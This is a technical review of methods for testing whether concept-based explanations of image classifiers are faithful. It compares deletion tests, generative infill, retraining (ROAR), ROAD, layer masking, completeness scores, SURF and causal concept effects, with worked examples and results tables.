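The left side is how much the edited picture reveals about the class. On the right, the first term is how much the remaining content adds once the mask is known, the second is how much the mask reveals by itself, and the third is how much the mask would add once the edited picture is known.

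Suppose the class is whether an object is on the left or the right, and an explanation correctly removes the object. The remaining content contains no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask's position completely determines the class, so the second term is 1 bit. If the hole is grey, the mask is visible in the picture, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A network trained on such pictures could always classify them correctly, even though the object is gone. If the infill were undetectable, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0.

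ACE's tests use a network that was not trained on edited pictures and so could not have learned from them, but ordinary networks can still recognise the outline of a removed object. To show this, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the object in each picture with a mask of exactly its shape. They then cut the mask into quarters and swapped these between opposite corners, which hid the same area but removed the object's outline and often uncovered parts of the object.

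Accuracy should be much higher with the broken mask. For sunglasses and obelisks, the gain was much smaller with grey or black infill than with a method that makes the network ignore the hole. Colour probably contributed too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. For T-shirts, accuracy could even be higher when the mask covered the object exactly.

In a deletion test, this leak makes the hidden concept seem less important than it is. In an insertion test, it can make the visible concepts seem more sufficient than they are. For example, if only the sky and the road are visible, their edges may trace the outline of a van.

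### Damage to neighbouring concepts

A mask that exactly fits an object still reveals its shape. A larger mask hides the shape better but covers more of the surroundings. A rectangle over the sunglasses may also hide the nose and ears, and an error could then be due to the loss of any of them.

Even an exact mask affects how the network processes neighbouring concepts, because a convolutional network computes each activation from a small window of the picture. Windows on the edge of the hole contain some infill and some of the neighbouring concept. When Balasubramanian and Feizi hid a square in the middle of a dog picture, high activations appeared after the first block of ResNet-50 along the square's top edge, which wasn't in the original photograph.

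ACE's overlapping segments make it harder to tell which concept the model relied on. Removing a "door" segment also removes the police logo on it, so the logo's effect is attributed to the door. Dividing each picture into regions that don't overlap would prevent this, but the logo would then belong to only one concept. A better check is to remove the logo alone, the rest of the door alone, and then both.

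### Kumar and Ahuja's case against deletion

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that such problems make deletion tests an unreliable measure of faithfulness. They have two main objections:

- **There is no agreed way to delete a concept.** The deletion should remove the concept completely and leave the others unchanged, but the usual infill values guarantee neither. Averaging over everything that could have been there would be more accurate, but it is expensive to compute.
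- **Nothing guarantees realistic inputs afterwards.** A network can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data, so its output may not reflect how it normally uses the concept.

Existing tests illustrate the first objection. ACE, MCD and CRAFT each delete concepts in a different way, and one test of another method, CDISCO, sets some of the network's weights to zero.

Kumar and Ahuja say that deleting a concept from the activations has the same problems as deleting it from the image. Suppose "wheel" is the direction (1, 0) and "window" is (0.6, 0.8). Erasing the wheel direction also changes one unit of window from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). The resulting activations may not resemble those of any real photograph.

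The second objection matters most if someone wants to manipulate the test's result. Earlier researchers had hidden a model's reliance on undesirable features by changing its behaviour on unrealistic inputs, while the model still used those features on normal inputs. Kumar and Ahuja therefore leave the input unchanged and check explanations with a simple linear function.

Their objections are strong reasons not to treat a drop in accuracy as a direct measure of reliance. But comparing the effects of two edits can still be informative if the edits are equally unnatural. The lack of a guarantee also leaves open how large the error is in a given case, and researchers have tried several ways to reduce it.

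### Generating what might have been there

Chang and colleagues fill the gap with content that fits the rest of the picture. Their method, FIDO (short for "fill in the dropout"), uses a generative model trained to complete photographs. If *r* is the hidden region and $x_{\setminus r}$ the rest of the picture, the aim is to find the classifier's average prediction over plausible completions:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\, p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r) \,\big]$$

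For example, suppose a classifier gives "police van" a probability of 90% when the completed door has a logo and 10% when it doesn't. If one in four completions has a logo, the average is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%.

FIDO searches for the smallest region that preserves or destroys the prediction. It gives every pixel its own probability of being hidden, tries many random masks and adjusts the probabilities, which takes about a minute per picture. To test the sufficient regions on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, Chang and colleagues used a score from Dabkowski and Gal. It takes the smallest rectangle around the region, enlarges it to full size and calculates

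$$s = \log \max(a,\, 0.05) - \log p$$

where *a* is the rectangle's share of the picture and *p* the probability of the right class. A low score means that a small crop supports a confident prediction. FIDO scored −0.021 with its best generator, compared with 0.836 when the same search used the average colour as infill. Dabkowski and Gal's method scored 0.076. The score uses crops without any infill, so the generator couldn't influence the final check directly.

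FIDO did worse on another measure. In 57% of pictures, its regions failed to match the box people drew around the object, compared with 47.8% for Dabkowski and Gal's method. Chang and colleagues argue that a region can contain the relevant evidence without covering the whole object, which is reasonable for a sufficient region.

Filling the deleted region with a generative model makes the picture more realistic, but the model can also put the deleted concept back. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which a generator may redraw because a snout is what most likely belongs there. Chang and colleagues expect better generators to improve their method, but a better generator would also be better at restoring a missing snout.

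The test then measures how the prediction changes when something plausible replaces the concept, not when the concept is absent. This is especially a problem for insertion. If only a seal's whiskers are visible and the generator draws the rest of the seal, a correct prediction shows that the generator recognised the whiskers, but the classifier might not have.

### Training again without the concept

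Hooker and colleagues address this problem by training a network on edited pictures. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from all training and test pictures. It then trains a network from scratch on the edited training pictures and measures its accuracy on the edited test pictures. The ACE experiments don't use retraining.

An artificial dataset shows the advantage of retraining. Only four of its 16 features contained information about the answer. Hooker and colleagues ranked the 12 useless features first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12.

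They then compared 18 versions of heatmap methods on three large image datasets, training five networks for every setting. Plain derivatives, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking. Only certain methods that combine many noisy heatmaps did much better.

Retraining removes most of the effect of unfamiliar pictures, but the new network isn't the one the explanation describes. Suppose the original network recognises police vans only by their logos. A new network trained without logos may learn to use the light bars on the roof instead, so its accuracy could stay high even though the original network relied on logos. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model and that accuracy may not fall until all redundant evidence is gone.

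They consider a drop in accuracy more informative, since the removed pixels were then very likely useful to the original model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a counterexample in which each picture has two pixels. The first determines the class and the second is random. An accurate explanation of a model that uses the second pixel gets a bad score, because the class is still easy to predict after that pixel is removed. A rule that always selects the first pixel gets a perfect score, although it contains no information about any model.

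ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class the removed pixels contained, but a network may not use all of that information.

Retraining also changes the problem with insertion. When Hooker and colleagues kept the pixels each method ranked most important, removed the rest and retrained the network, all the methods scored in a narrow range. A new network can apparently learn from almost any selection of pixels, so this test hardly distinguishes a good explanation from a bad one.

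### Making the edit hard to notice

Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD (remove and debias), needs no retraining and leaves no obvious hole in the image. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the edit from the exact averages.

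The researchers ranked eight heatmap methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. Removing the least important pixels first resembles insertion, because the most important ones stay visible. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that they are identical, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

| Comparison of rankings on CIFAR-10 | Fixed colour | ROAD's infill |
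|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, a method's rank on one test therefore didn't predict its rank on the other. With ROAD's infill, the tests agreed much more, and retraining barely changed the rankings anymore. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The tests need not agree perfectly, since a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

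ROAD keeps the original network, which is a major advantage over ROAR. However, its infill suits scattered pixels better than whole concepts. In a wheel-sized hole, most missing pixels have only missing neighbours, so the equations produce a smooth blend of the colours around the edge. A network could probably still recognise that blend as a round patch, so the test would measure the effect of replacing the wheel with a patch, not just of removing it.

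ROAR and ROAD also share a bias toward smoothed heatmaps, which matters for concepts. Song and colleagues smoothed heatmaps without using the picture or the network, so the smoothing couldn't add any information about the network. It still improved the ROAR score in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the type of smoothing, and the ROAD score in 76 or 78.

This is probably because removing pixels according to a smoothed heatmap takes out connected areas instead of scattered pixels. In a test on bird pictures, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. A method with large, compact concepts can therefore score better than one with scattered concepts, even if neither reflects what the network uses. A fair random control needs to match the shape of the removed area as well as its size.

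### Making the network skip the gap

Vision transformers can avoid infill. They divide a picture into square patches and turn each one into a list of numbers called a token, so a patch can be hidden by leaving out its token. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small transformer often kept its prediction with large parts of the picture missing. Deleting patches in the order given by its own explanation now also changed its predictions faster than using the other three explanations, so the deletion test could tell them apart. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives newer examples of pictures that transformers still classify correctly when they skip the hidden parts, while ResNet-50 chooses a plausible but wrong class.

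This doesn't work for convolutional networks such as Inception-V3, which need a complete grid of pixels. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore developed layer masking, which passes a mask through the network along with the image. At each layer, it fills a narrow strip just inside the removed region with the average of neighbouring values to avoid a sharp edge, and ignores the rest of the region.

ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of over 70% on ImageNet with half of each picture hidden in small squares. Hiding the most important squares first did more damage than hiding squares at random (an average curve height of 0.484 compared with 0.577). When the squares were hidden with grey, the random order did more damage.

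Grobrügge and colleagues adapted layer masking for HU-MCD, a newer version of MCD. HU-MCD cuts pictures into objects and parts with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines drawn by people. The model's outlines are so exact that filling a strip around them could erase the shape of a tyre. HU-MCD therefore starts masking only after the first layer, so the network being explained also receives a narrow band of the picture around each segment. If a segment covers more than 25% of the picture, HU-MCD shrinks it slightly so that a large piece of background doesn't reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

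The researchers tested HU-MCD on 500 images from ten ImageNet classes. It beat ACE and MCD on deletion and did at least about as well as MCD on insertion. The researchers followed the original implementations of ACE and MCD, so HU-MCD's lead may partly reflect its gentler way of hiding concepts. HU-MCD also ranks concepts for each image, while ACE uses one ranking per class.

HU-MCD's concepts were also easier to recognise. In a study, 41 participants matched a highlighted region to the right concept 70% of the time for HU-MCD, 43% for ACE and 31% for MCD. This matters for deletion tests because their results are useful only if people can tell what the researchers removed.

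Layer masking avoids foreign colours and reduces the influence of the outline, but it changes the network's calculation. Near the end, ResNet-50 averages its activations over a 7 × 7 grid. If a wheel occupies 5 of the 49 positions, layer masking averages over only those 5, whereas in the full picture they would have 5/49 of the weight. The test therefore measures how the network would classify a picture that consists entirely of a wheel, which may overstate how much the wheel contributes to a normal prediction.

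### A matched random deletion

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) combines regenerated input with a stricter control. It examines systems that look for crimes and accidents in surveillance footage. These detectors receive features, which are numbers that another network has computed from the video, instead of the pixels themselves.

A network first predicts a graph of the people or objects in the video, their actions and the outcomes, such as a police officer, an arrest and a restrained suspect. A generative model then adds noise to the real features and reconstructs them, guided by the graph. To test a detector, the researchers delete part of the graph, reconstruct the features again and compare the detector's performance with its performance under the full graph. They score performance from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance.

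They checked three alternative explanations for any drop:

- **The reconstruction itself.** Reconstructing the features with the full graph changed the performance of six detectors by at most 0.3 points.
- **The number of deleted items.** Deleting everything that led to an outcome cost each detector between 4.2 and 6.8 points. Deleting the same number of random items had effects between a gain of 1.5 points and a loss of 1.1.
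- **The size of the change.** The random deletion typically moved the features further from the full reconstruction, but it cost the detectors nothing on average.

The researchers also trained a generator to make the important deletions look different, but it failed the comparison with random deletion for five of the six detectors. A generator trained to produce a contrast can evidently create one that has little to do with the detector.

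However, a similar concern applies to the network that represents the graph. It was trained to represent the graph without outcomes differently from the full graph, and its training used labels for which videos were anomalous. Without this part of the training, both kinds of deletion had small effects that were statistically indistinguishable. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev conclude that targeted deletion requires this training. However, the result therefore depends on how they built the tool.

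The result measures how much a detector's score depends on the content that the graph adds to the reconstruction, and the researchers are careful not to call it the removal of a concept. Deleting an item also deletes everything that follows from it, so the test has a similar overlap problem. The graphs aren't unique either, since three AI models often disagreed about how the events in a video were connected.

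ACE could use a similar control by hiding random segments that match each concept in area and shape, and filling them in the same way. If hiding logos lowered accuracy by 30 points and hiding matched segments lowered it by 22, only the 8-point difference would be evidence that logos matter more to the network than other parts of the image.

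## What do other tests of reliance show?

Some tests avoid the trouble with infill by never deleting anything from a picture. Most of them measure how much of each of a few concepts a picture contains, then check how well these amounts predict the network's output. Another approach changes the process that produces the pictures to make one version with a concept and one without it.

### Predicting from the concepts alone

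Several concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still account for few of a network's predictions. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes a completeness score, which measures how much of its accuracy a network keeps when it receives only information about the concepts.

For each part of a picture *x*, the test takes the dot product of the activations with each concept's direction and sets small values to zero. A small auxiliary network *g* converts these concept amounts, *v*(*x*), back into activations. The later layers of the original network, *h*, then turn the activations into a prediction as usual. Only *g* learns anything during the test. If Acc is accuracy, *f* the complete network and $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, the score is

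$$\eta = \frac{\max_g \text{Acc}\big(h(g(v(x)))\big) - a_r}{\text{Acc}(f) - a_r}$$

Suppose a network recognises 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, while random guessing would give 2%. If it reaches 72% accuracy from the concept amounts alone, completeness is (0.72 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.80.

Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example of why a set of concepts needs its own score. A network outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts is present and 0 otherwise. Each concept is independently present with probability 1/2. Knowing all but one of the concepts predicts the output no better than guessing, so completeness is 0. Adding the missing concept raises it to 1. TCAV could easily miss all of these concepts, because adding a concept raises the output in half of the pictures and lowers it in the other half.

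The researchers divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A concept's importance (ConceptSHAP) is the average increase in completeness when it is added to the set, across all possible orders of adding the concepts. In the coin-flip example with two concepts, each gets 0.5. But two concepts that always occur together, each complete by itself, also get 0.5 each. ConceptSHAP therefore doesn't distinguish a pair that the network needs from a pair of backups, which is possible by comparing the sizes of the SSC and SDC.

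### Images with a known answer

Yeh and colleagues also made pictures for which they knew the relevant concepts. Each of 15 kinds of shape had a 50% chance of appearing in a picture, in a random colour. A network had to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. One label, for example, was positive if the second, third or fourth shape was present. The network was 99.9% accurate, so it must have used information about the five relevant shapes.

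Several methods were then tested on finding five concepts. For each concept, people saw its ten closest examples and named the shape the examples had in common. Eight people judged each method.

| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 | Concepts on which people agreed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ACE with superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE with patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| K-means on activations | 3.75 | 4.75 |
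| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 |

ACE did better than chance, since five shapes picked at random would include 1.67 relevant ones on average. People agreed on what nearly all of ACE's concepts showed, but those concepts included only about three of the five relevant shapes. The other concepts must have been irrelevant shapes or duplicates. This is direct evidence that a concept can be coherent to people without the network needing it.

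The comparison puts ACE at a disadvantage because ACE normally forms 25 clusters and then ranks them. With only five concepts to find, a single duplicate lowers the score by a fifth of the maximum. The winning method's objective also suits the task better. It searches for concepts that maximise completeness, and only the five relevant shapes in these pictures help with that, whereas ACE searches for any pattern that recurs.

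In another experiment, the researchers added concepts to real data. They used four concepts, whose completeness was 0.97, to explain a network that rates film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They then appended five passages typical of one concept to every test review. Passages of blunt criticism lowered the average rating from 0.516 to 0.103, and passages of strong praise raised it to 0.678. Five random sentences, which control for the added length, lowered it only from 0.516 to 0.498.

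The importance scores didn't follow the same order, though. Blunt criticism had a lower ConceptSHAP value (0.280) than a milder kind of negativity (0.306), even though the milder concept lowered the rating only to 0.364. The researchers suspect that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that blunt criticism doesn't cover. If so, blunt criticism can change a prediction more than the milder concept can, but it explains fewer predictions.

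### Rebuilding the activations

ICE needs no auxiliary network, because it describes activations as a mixture of concepts that one can simply add up again. Zhang and colleagues feed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the network and compare its output $\hat{F}$ with the original output *F*. For labels, they report the share of pictures with the same label. For class scores, they report the relative error:

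$$\text{Error} = \frac{\sum_i |F(i) - \hat{F}(i)|}{\sum_i |F(i)|}$$

If three pictures have class scores of 10, 8 and 12, and the rebuilt activations give 9, 8.5 and 10.5, the error is 3/30, or 10%.

The researchers tried 5 to 50 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and for 200 kinds of bird. PCA, whose concepts people found hardest to recognise, preserved the output best. NMF came close, and k-means, the stand-in for ACE, was worst. With 30 or more concepts, NMF and PCA were accurate enough to replace the network's last layers, lowering accuracy by 2 to 5%. Both measures are somewhat lenient, because the label test included only five candidate classes and the error covered only the correct class.

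Comparing outputs is safer than comparing activations. Suppose the score for "police van" is ten times the first activation and the score for "ambulance" is ten times the second. A picture with activations (1.02, 1.00) gets scores of 10.2 and 10.0, so the network predicts "police van". If reconstructing the activations from the concepts gives (1.00, 1.01), the scores become 10.0 and 10.1, and the prediction changes to "ambulance" even though each activation changed by less than 2%.

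*FACE* found the same mismatch on ImageNet with ResNet-34. ICE rebuilt the activations more accurately than FACE (error 0.296 vs. 0.497), but the probabilities the network predicted from them were further from the original ones (divergence 0.359 vs. 0.220). For the dog breed "English springer", ICE and CRAFT kept the right label but shifted the class probabilities considerably.

FACE's penalty on this divergence comes with a mathematical guarantee. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities before and after rebuilding, then

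$$\sum_i |p_i - q_i| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)}$$

At a divergence of 0.220, the right side is about 0.66. The guarantee is valid but loose, because it allows a third of the total probability to move between classes.

### How much of the classifier the concepts cover

The completeness score in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* requires neither test pictures nor labels. It uses the weight vector *w* that turns the last activations into a class score. If $w^\perp$ is the part of *w* at right angles to all the concepts, the score is

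$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^\perp|^2}{|w|^2}$$

With *w* = (6, 3, 2) and concepts that span the first two dimensions, $w^\perp$ is (0, 0, 2) and completeness is 1 − 4/49, or about 0.92.

Adding dimensions always raises the score, so the score means little without the number of dimensions. MCD's concepts for a ResNet50 scored 0.5 with about 210 of 2,048 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would cover about 10% of the squared weight on average, so the concepts captured something specific to the classes. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for ACE, which has no measure of how complete its concepts are.

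Completeness also varied with the network's training. Five concepts per class reached 0.89 for one ResNet50 but only 0.49 for another trained with a newer procedure, although the second network was slightly more accurate on the ten test classes (84% compared with 80%). A low score may therefore mean that the network uses many different directions rather than that the method found bad ones.

### SURF: a surrogate simple enough to follow

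Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests because nobody can guarantee that the removal is clean or the result realistic. They argue that these alternatives are too generous as well. Any such test needs a surrogate, a function that calculates the network's output from the explanation. They think the surrogate should be simple because it stands for the reasoning a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.

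If an explanation lists two units of wheel and three of logo, ICE's test uses these amounts to rebuild 2,048 activations and runs them through the network's last layer. No reader could do that, so a good result doesn't show that the list explains the prediction. Yeh and colleagues' test is even more complex, because *g* can have about a million adjustable parameters and may compensate for a poor set of concepts. Neither test uses the importance scores, so shuffling a method's entire ranking wouldn't change the result.

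Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept's amount by its importance and adds up the products:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the amount of class *i*'s *k*th concept in the picture, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. If wheel has an importance of 1.5 and logo 2, the predicted score for "police van" is 1.5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 9. Apart from a constant, a network's last layer computes scores the same way, so a perfect explanation exists in principle.

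SURF then compares the surrogate with the network across all *C* classes. One measure is the average absolute error in the class scores. The other is half the total difference in probabilities, which is a simple case of the earth mover's distance:

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_i |y_i - \hat{y}_i|, \qquad \text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

In the second formula, $p_i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ are the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to class *i*. Both measures are averages over the test pictures, and lower values are better. The following invented case shows why the other classes matter:

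| Class | Network's score | Surrogate's score | Network's probability | Surrogate's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police van | 5 | 5 | 72% | 72% |
| Ambulance | 4 | 1 | 27% | 1% |
| School bus | 1 | 4 | 1% | 27% |

The label is right and the score for "police van" is exact, so ICE's measures would show no error. But the explanation is wrong about which class was the close alternative. SURF's errors are 2.0 for the scores and about 0.25 for the probabilities.

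### The check with random concepts

A measure of faithfulness should give worse results for explanations made of random numbers. Kumar and Ahuja tested this on a ResNet50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes. They began with a perfect explanation, which has one concept per class, taken directly from the weights of the last layer. They then randomised the importance scores, and finally the concepts as well. The table shows the error in the probabilities.

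| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Yeh and colleagues' | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF gave the expected result at every step. ICE's surrogate didn't detect the random importances because it doesn't use importances. The surrogate of Yeh and colleagues scored far better with random concepts than with perfect ones, a serious failure for a test of faithfulness.

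But the setup may partly explain that failure. In the original test, *g* receives the amounts of all the concepts at once. Here it had to rebuild all the activations from the single concept of one class at a time, which is much harder. Passing this check is a minimum requirement, and SURF's perfect result was guaranteed because its formula copies the last layer and the perfect explanation consists of that layer's weights.

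A reader would also learn nothing from the perfect explanation, because its concept for police vans is "whatever raises the score for police vans". Kumar and Ahuja therefore want SURF to be used alongside a test of whether people understand the concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also concede that FaCT's exact contributions don't guarantee interpretable concepts.

### Which methods did best on SURF?

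Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per class. ACE was not among them, but several of its successors were. These are the results for the same 101 classes:

| Method | Error in probabilities | Average error in class scores | Same label as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
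| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |

The sparse autoencoder, which had 505 concepts and used five per picture, came first. It also had the lowest error in probabilities on two other networks, although its error on one of them, VGG11, was 0.567. For a network that estimates people's ages, its explanations differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average. On a task with several facial attributes, MCD matched 96.6% of the network's answers, while the autoencoder matched 81.9%. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

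Some of these errors may come from the units of the importance scores more than from the concepts. CRAFT's scores are shares of variation (Sobol indices), and nobody designed them to be multiplied by the amount of a concept to give a class score. CRAFT got most labels right but had a large error in probabilities, much like the test with perfect concepts and random importances, where 97.5% of labels were right. The scores could still rank the concepts correctly, even though a reader who sees "logo: 0.4" can't calculate the prediction from it, as Kumar and Ahuja would point out.

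SURF also requires the concepts for "police van" to predict a low score for a picture of a goldfish. Most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class, and the researchers think this is one reason for the poor results. The sparse autoencoder uses the same concepts for all classes. ACE also finds its concepts for "police van" in pictures of police vans, so it would probably have the same difficulty as most of the methods.

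SURF couldn't score ACE as Ghorbani and colleagues used it, because their experiments used an earlier layer and SURF works only at the final layer, where the class score is a weighted sum. Kumar and Ahuja leave extending SURF to earlier layers for future work.

They also didn't apply the random-concept check to deletion tests, so their case against deletion rests on argument alone. The original ACE experiments included removing concepts in random order, which is similar to using random importances, and removing them in ACE's order had a larger effect. Nobody in these studies repeated the deletion test with random concepts in place of ACE's.

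### A complete set with a useless concept

SURF and the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues share a weakness that no choice of surrogate can fix. Suppose a network tells police vans from delivery vans by the police logo alone. In the available pictures, every police van stands on asphalt and every delivery van on gravel. The network's activations also encode the road surface, but its last layer gives this information no weight.

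| Concepts | Accuracy from the concepts alone | Completeness | Police vans still recognised after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| Asphalt | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Logo and asphalt | 100% | 1 | 0% |

The auxiliary network *g* can learn that asphalt goes with the activations of police vans, so asphalt is complete by itself. SURF could also give a perfect result to an explanation that assigns all the importance to asphalt, because the amounts of asphalt and logo rise and fall together. But removing the asphalt changes nothing, so asphalt fails the SDC test and belongs to no smallest destroying set, even though the set {logo, asphalt} is complete.

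MCD's score would get this case right, since the weight vector has no component in the direction of asphalt. It can go wrong in the opposite way when the classifier has weights for directions that hardly vary in real pictures. For example, the roughly 147 PCA concepts per class in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* were as complete as MCD's concepts, but deleting more concepts after the first hardly changed accuracy. Most of them were barely active in the test pictures, so they added to completeness without affecting the predictions.

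### Changing the concept at its source

To separate asphalt from the logo, someone has to look at pictures where only one of them changes. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's effect by such changes:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)\big]$$

*I* is a picture, and *do*(*C* = 1) means that one intervenes in the process that generates pictures so that the concept is present, while leaving everything else as it would have been. This differs from selecting pictures that happen to contain the concept, because those also tend to contain whatever usually accompanies it. (Statisticians call this quantity the average causal effect, or ACE, which has nothing to do with the method of that name.)

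The researchers trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and how closely colour matched direction varied between datasets. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. Repainting a bar had no effect, so the CaCE was 0, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

With other datasets, the network did come to rely on colour. Goyal and colleagues could repaint every bar, so they knew the true effect in each case.

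| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Estimate from generated pictures | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

TCAV gave high scores throughout, even where colour had no effect. Its scores were also high throughout a more realistic task, where the researchers pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. When the object appeared in 60% of one class and 40% of the other, its true effect was 0.13 but its TCAV score was 0.72. Since ACE ranks concepts by TCAV scores, asphalt could rank highly just because police vans usually stand on it.

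Photographs can't be repainted at will, so the researchers estimate the effect with a conditional variational autoencoder, a model that generates pictures from labels and random numbers. They keep the random numbers and the class label fixed, switch the concept's label on and off, and compare the classifier's outputs for the two pictures. The table shows these estimates. Another version of the method starts from a real picture. For a woman with glasses, one classifier's probability for "woman" fell from 88% to 40% in a generated version without the glasses. In that classifier's training pictures, 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. This version was much less accurate on the bars, where it estimated an effect of 0.30 and the true effect was 0.58.

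The generator can also learn the unwanted correlation and draw a car whenever it should add a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the estimate is large for the class label and near zero for a meaningless label. Their model passed both checks on coloured digits, but they stress that passing doesn't prove an estimate correct.

CaCE needs a label on each training picture for whether the concept is present, but ACE only supplies a cluster of example segments. CaCE also requires that one concept can be switched on or off without changing the others. ACE's wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces would violate this condition, since the same patch of water can hardly become calm and stay wavy.

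A concept's effect is also lower when the network can rely on another concept instead. If a network recognises a police van from either a wheel or a logo, and 70% of the pictures show a logo, adding a wheel changes the prediction only in the other 30%, so its effect is 0.3. If every picture shows a logo, the effect is 0, even though the network can recognise a van from its wheels.

### Do the tests measure one thing?

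Testing concepts by removing each one can give the opposite ranking from testing them by keeping only that one, even when both tests work perfectly. Suppose a network's score for "police van" is 0.6 if a wheel or a logo is visible, plus 0.3 if a light bar is visible. A picture that shows all three gets a score of 0.9.

| Concept | Score from the concept alone | Score after removing it |
|---|---|---|
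| Wheel | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Light bar | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The wheel is the better explanation if we want to know what is sufficient, and the light bar is better if we want to know what the score depends on.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals occur among three common measures for explanations of single predictions. Sufficiency is the familiar test of keeping only the selected features, and comprehensiveness is the test of removing them. Infidelity measures how badly the importance scores predict the effects of changes to the input. For each pair of measures, there is a case in which they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

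The third measure has its own difficulty with the police van. Removing the wheel or the logo alone doesn't change the score, which suggests an importance of 0 for each. But removing both lowers the score by 0.6, so assigning one number to each concept and adding them can't predict all of these changes.

Shanklin and colleagues sort eight measures into three families by whether they check the predicted changes, the dependence on the selected features, or the support that remains when one keeps only those features. They study features and selected parts of an input rather than sets of concepts, but the SDC test clearly resembles the measures of dependence, and the SSC test resembles the measures of support. SURF and the completeness scores don't fit as easily, because they evaluate a substitute for the network instead of comparing the network's outputs for different inputs.

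In their view, the measures disagree because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A list of important features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, so the right measure depends on what people use the explanation for. One of their examples is a notice that tells someone why a bank refused them a loan. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together raise a risk score by 4 points, but neither does so alone, while late payments add 3 points and frequent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally gives the first two reasons 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the reasons named.

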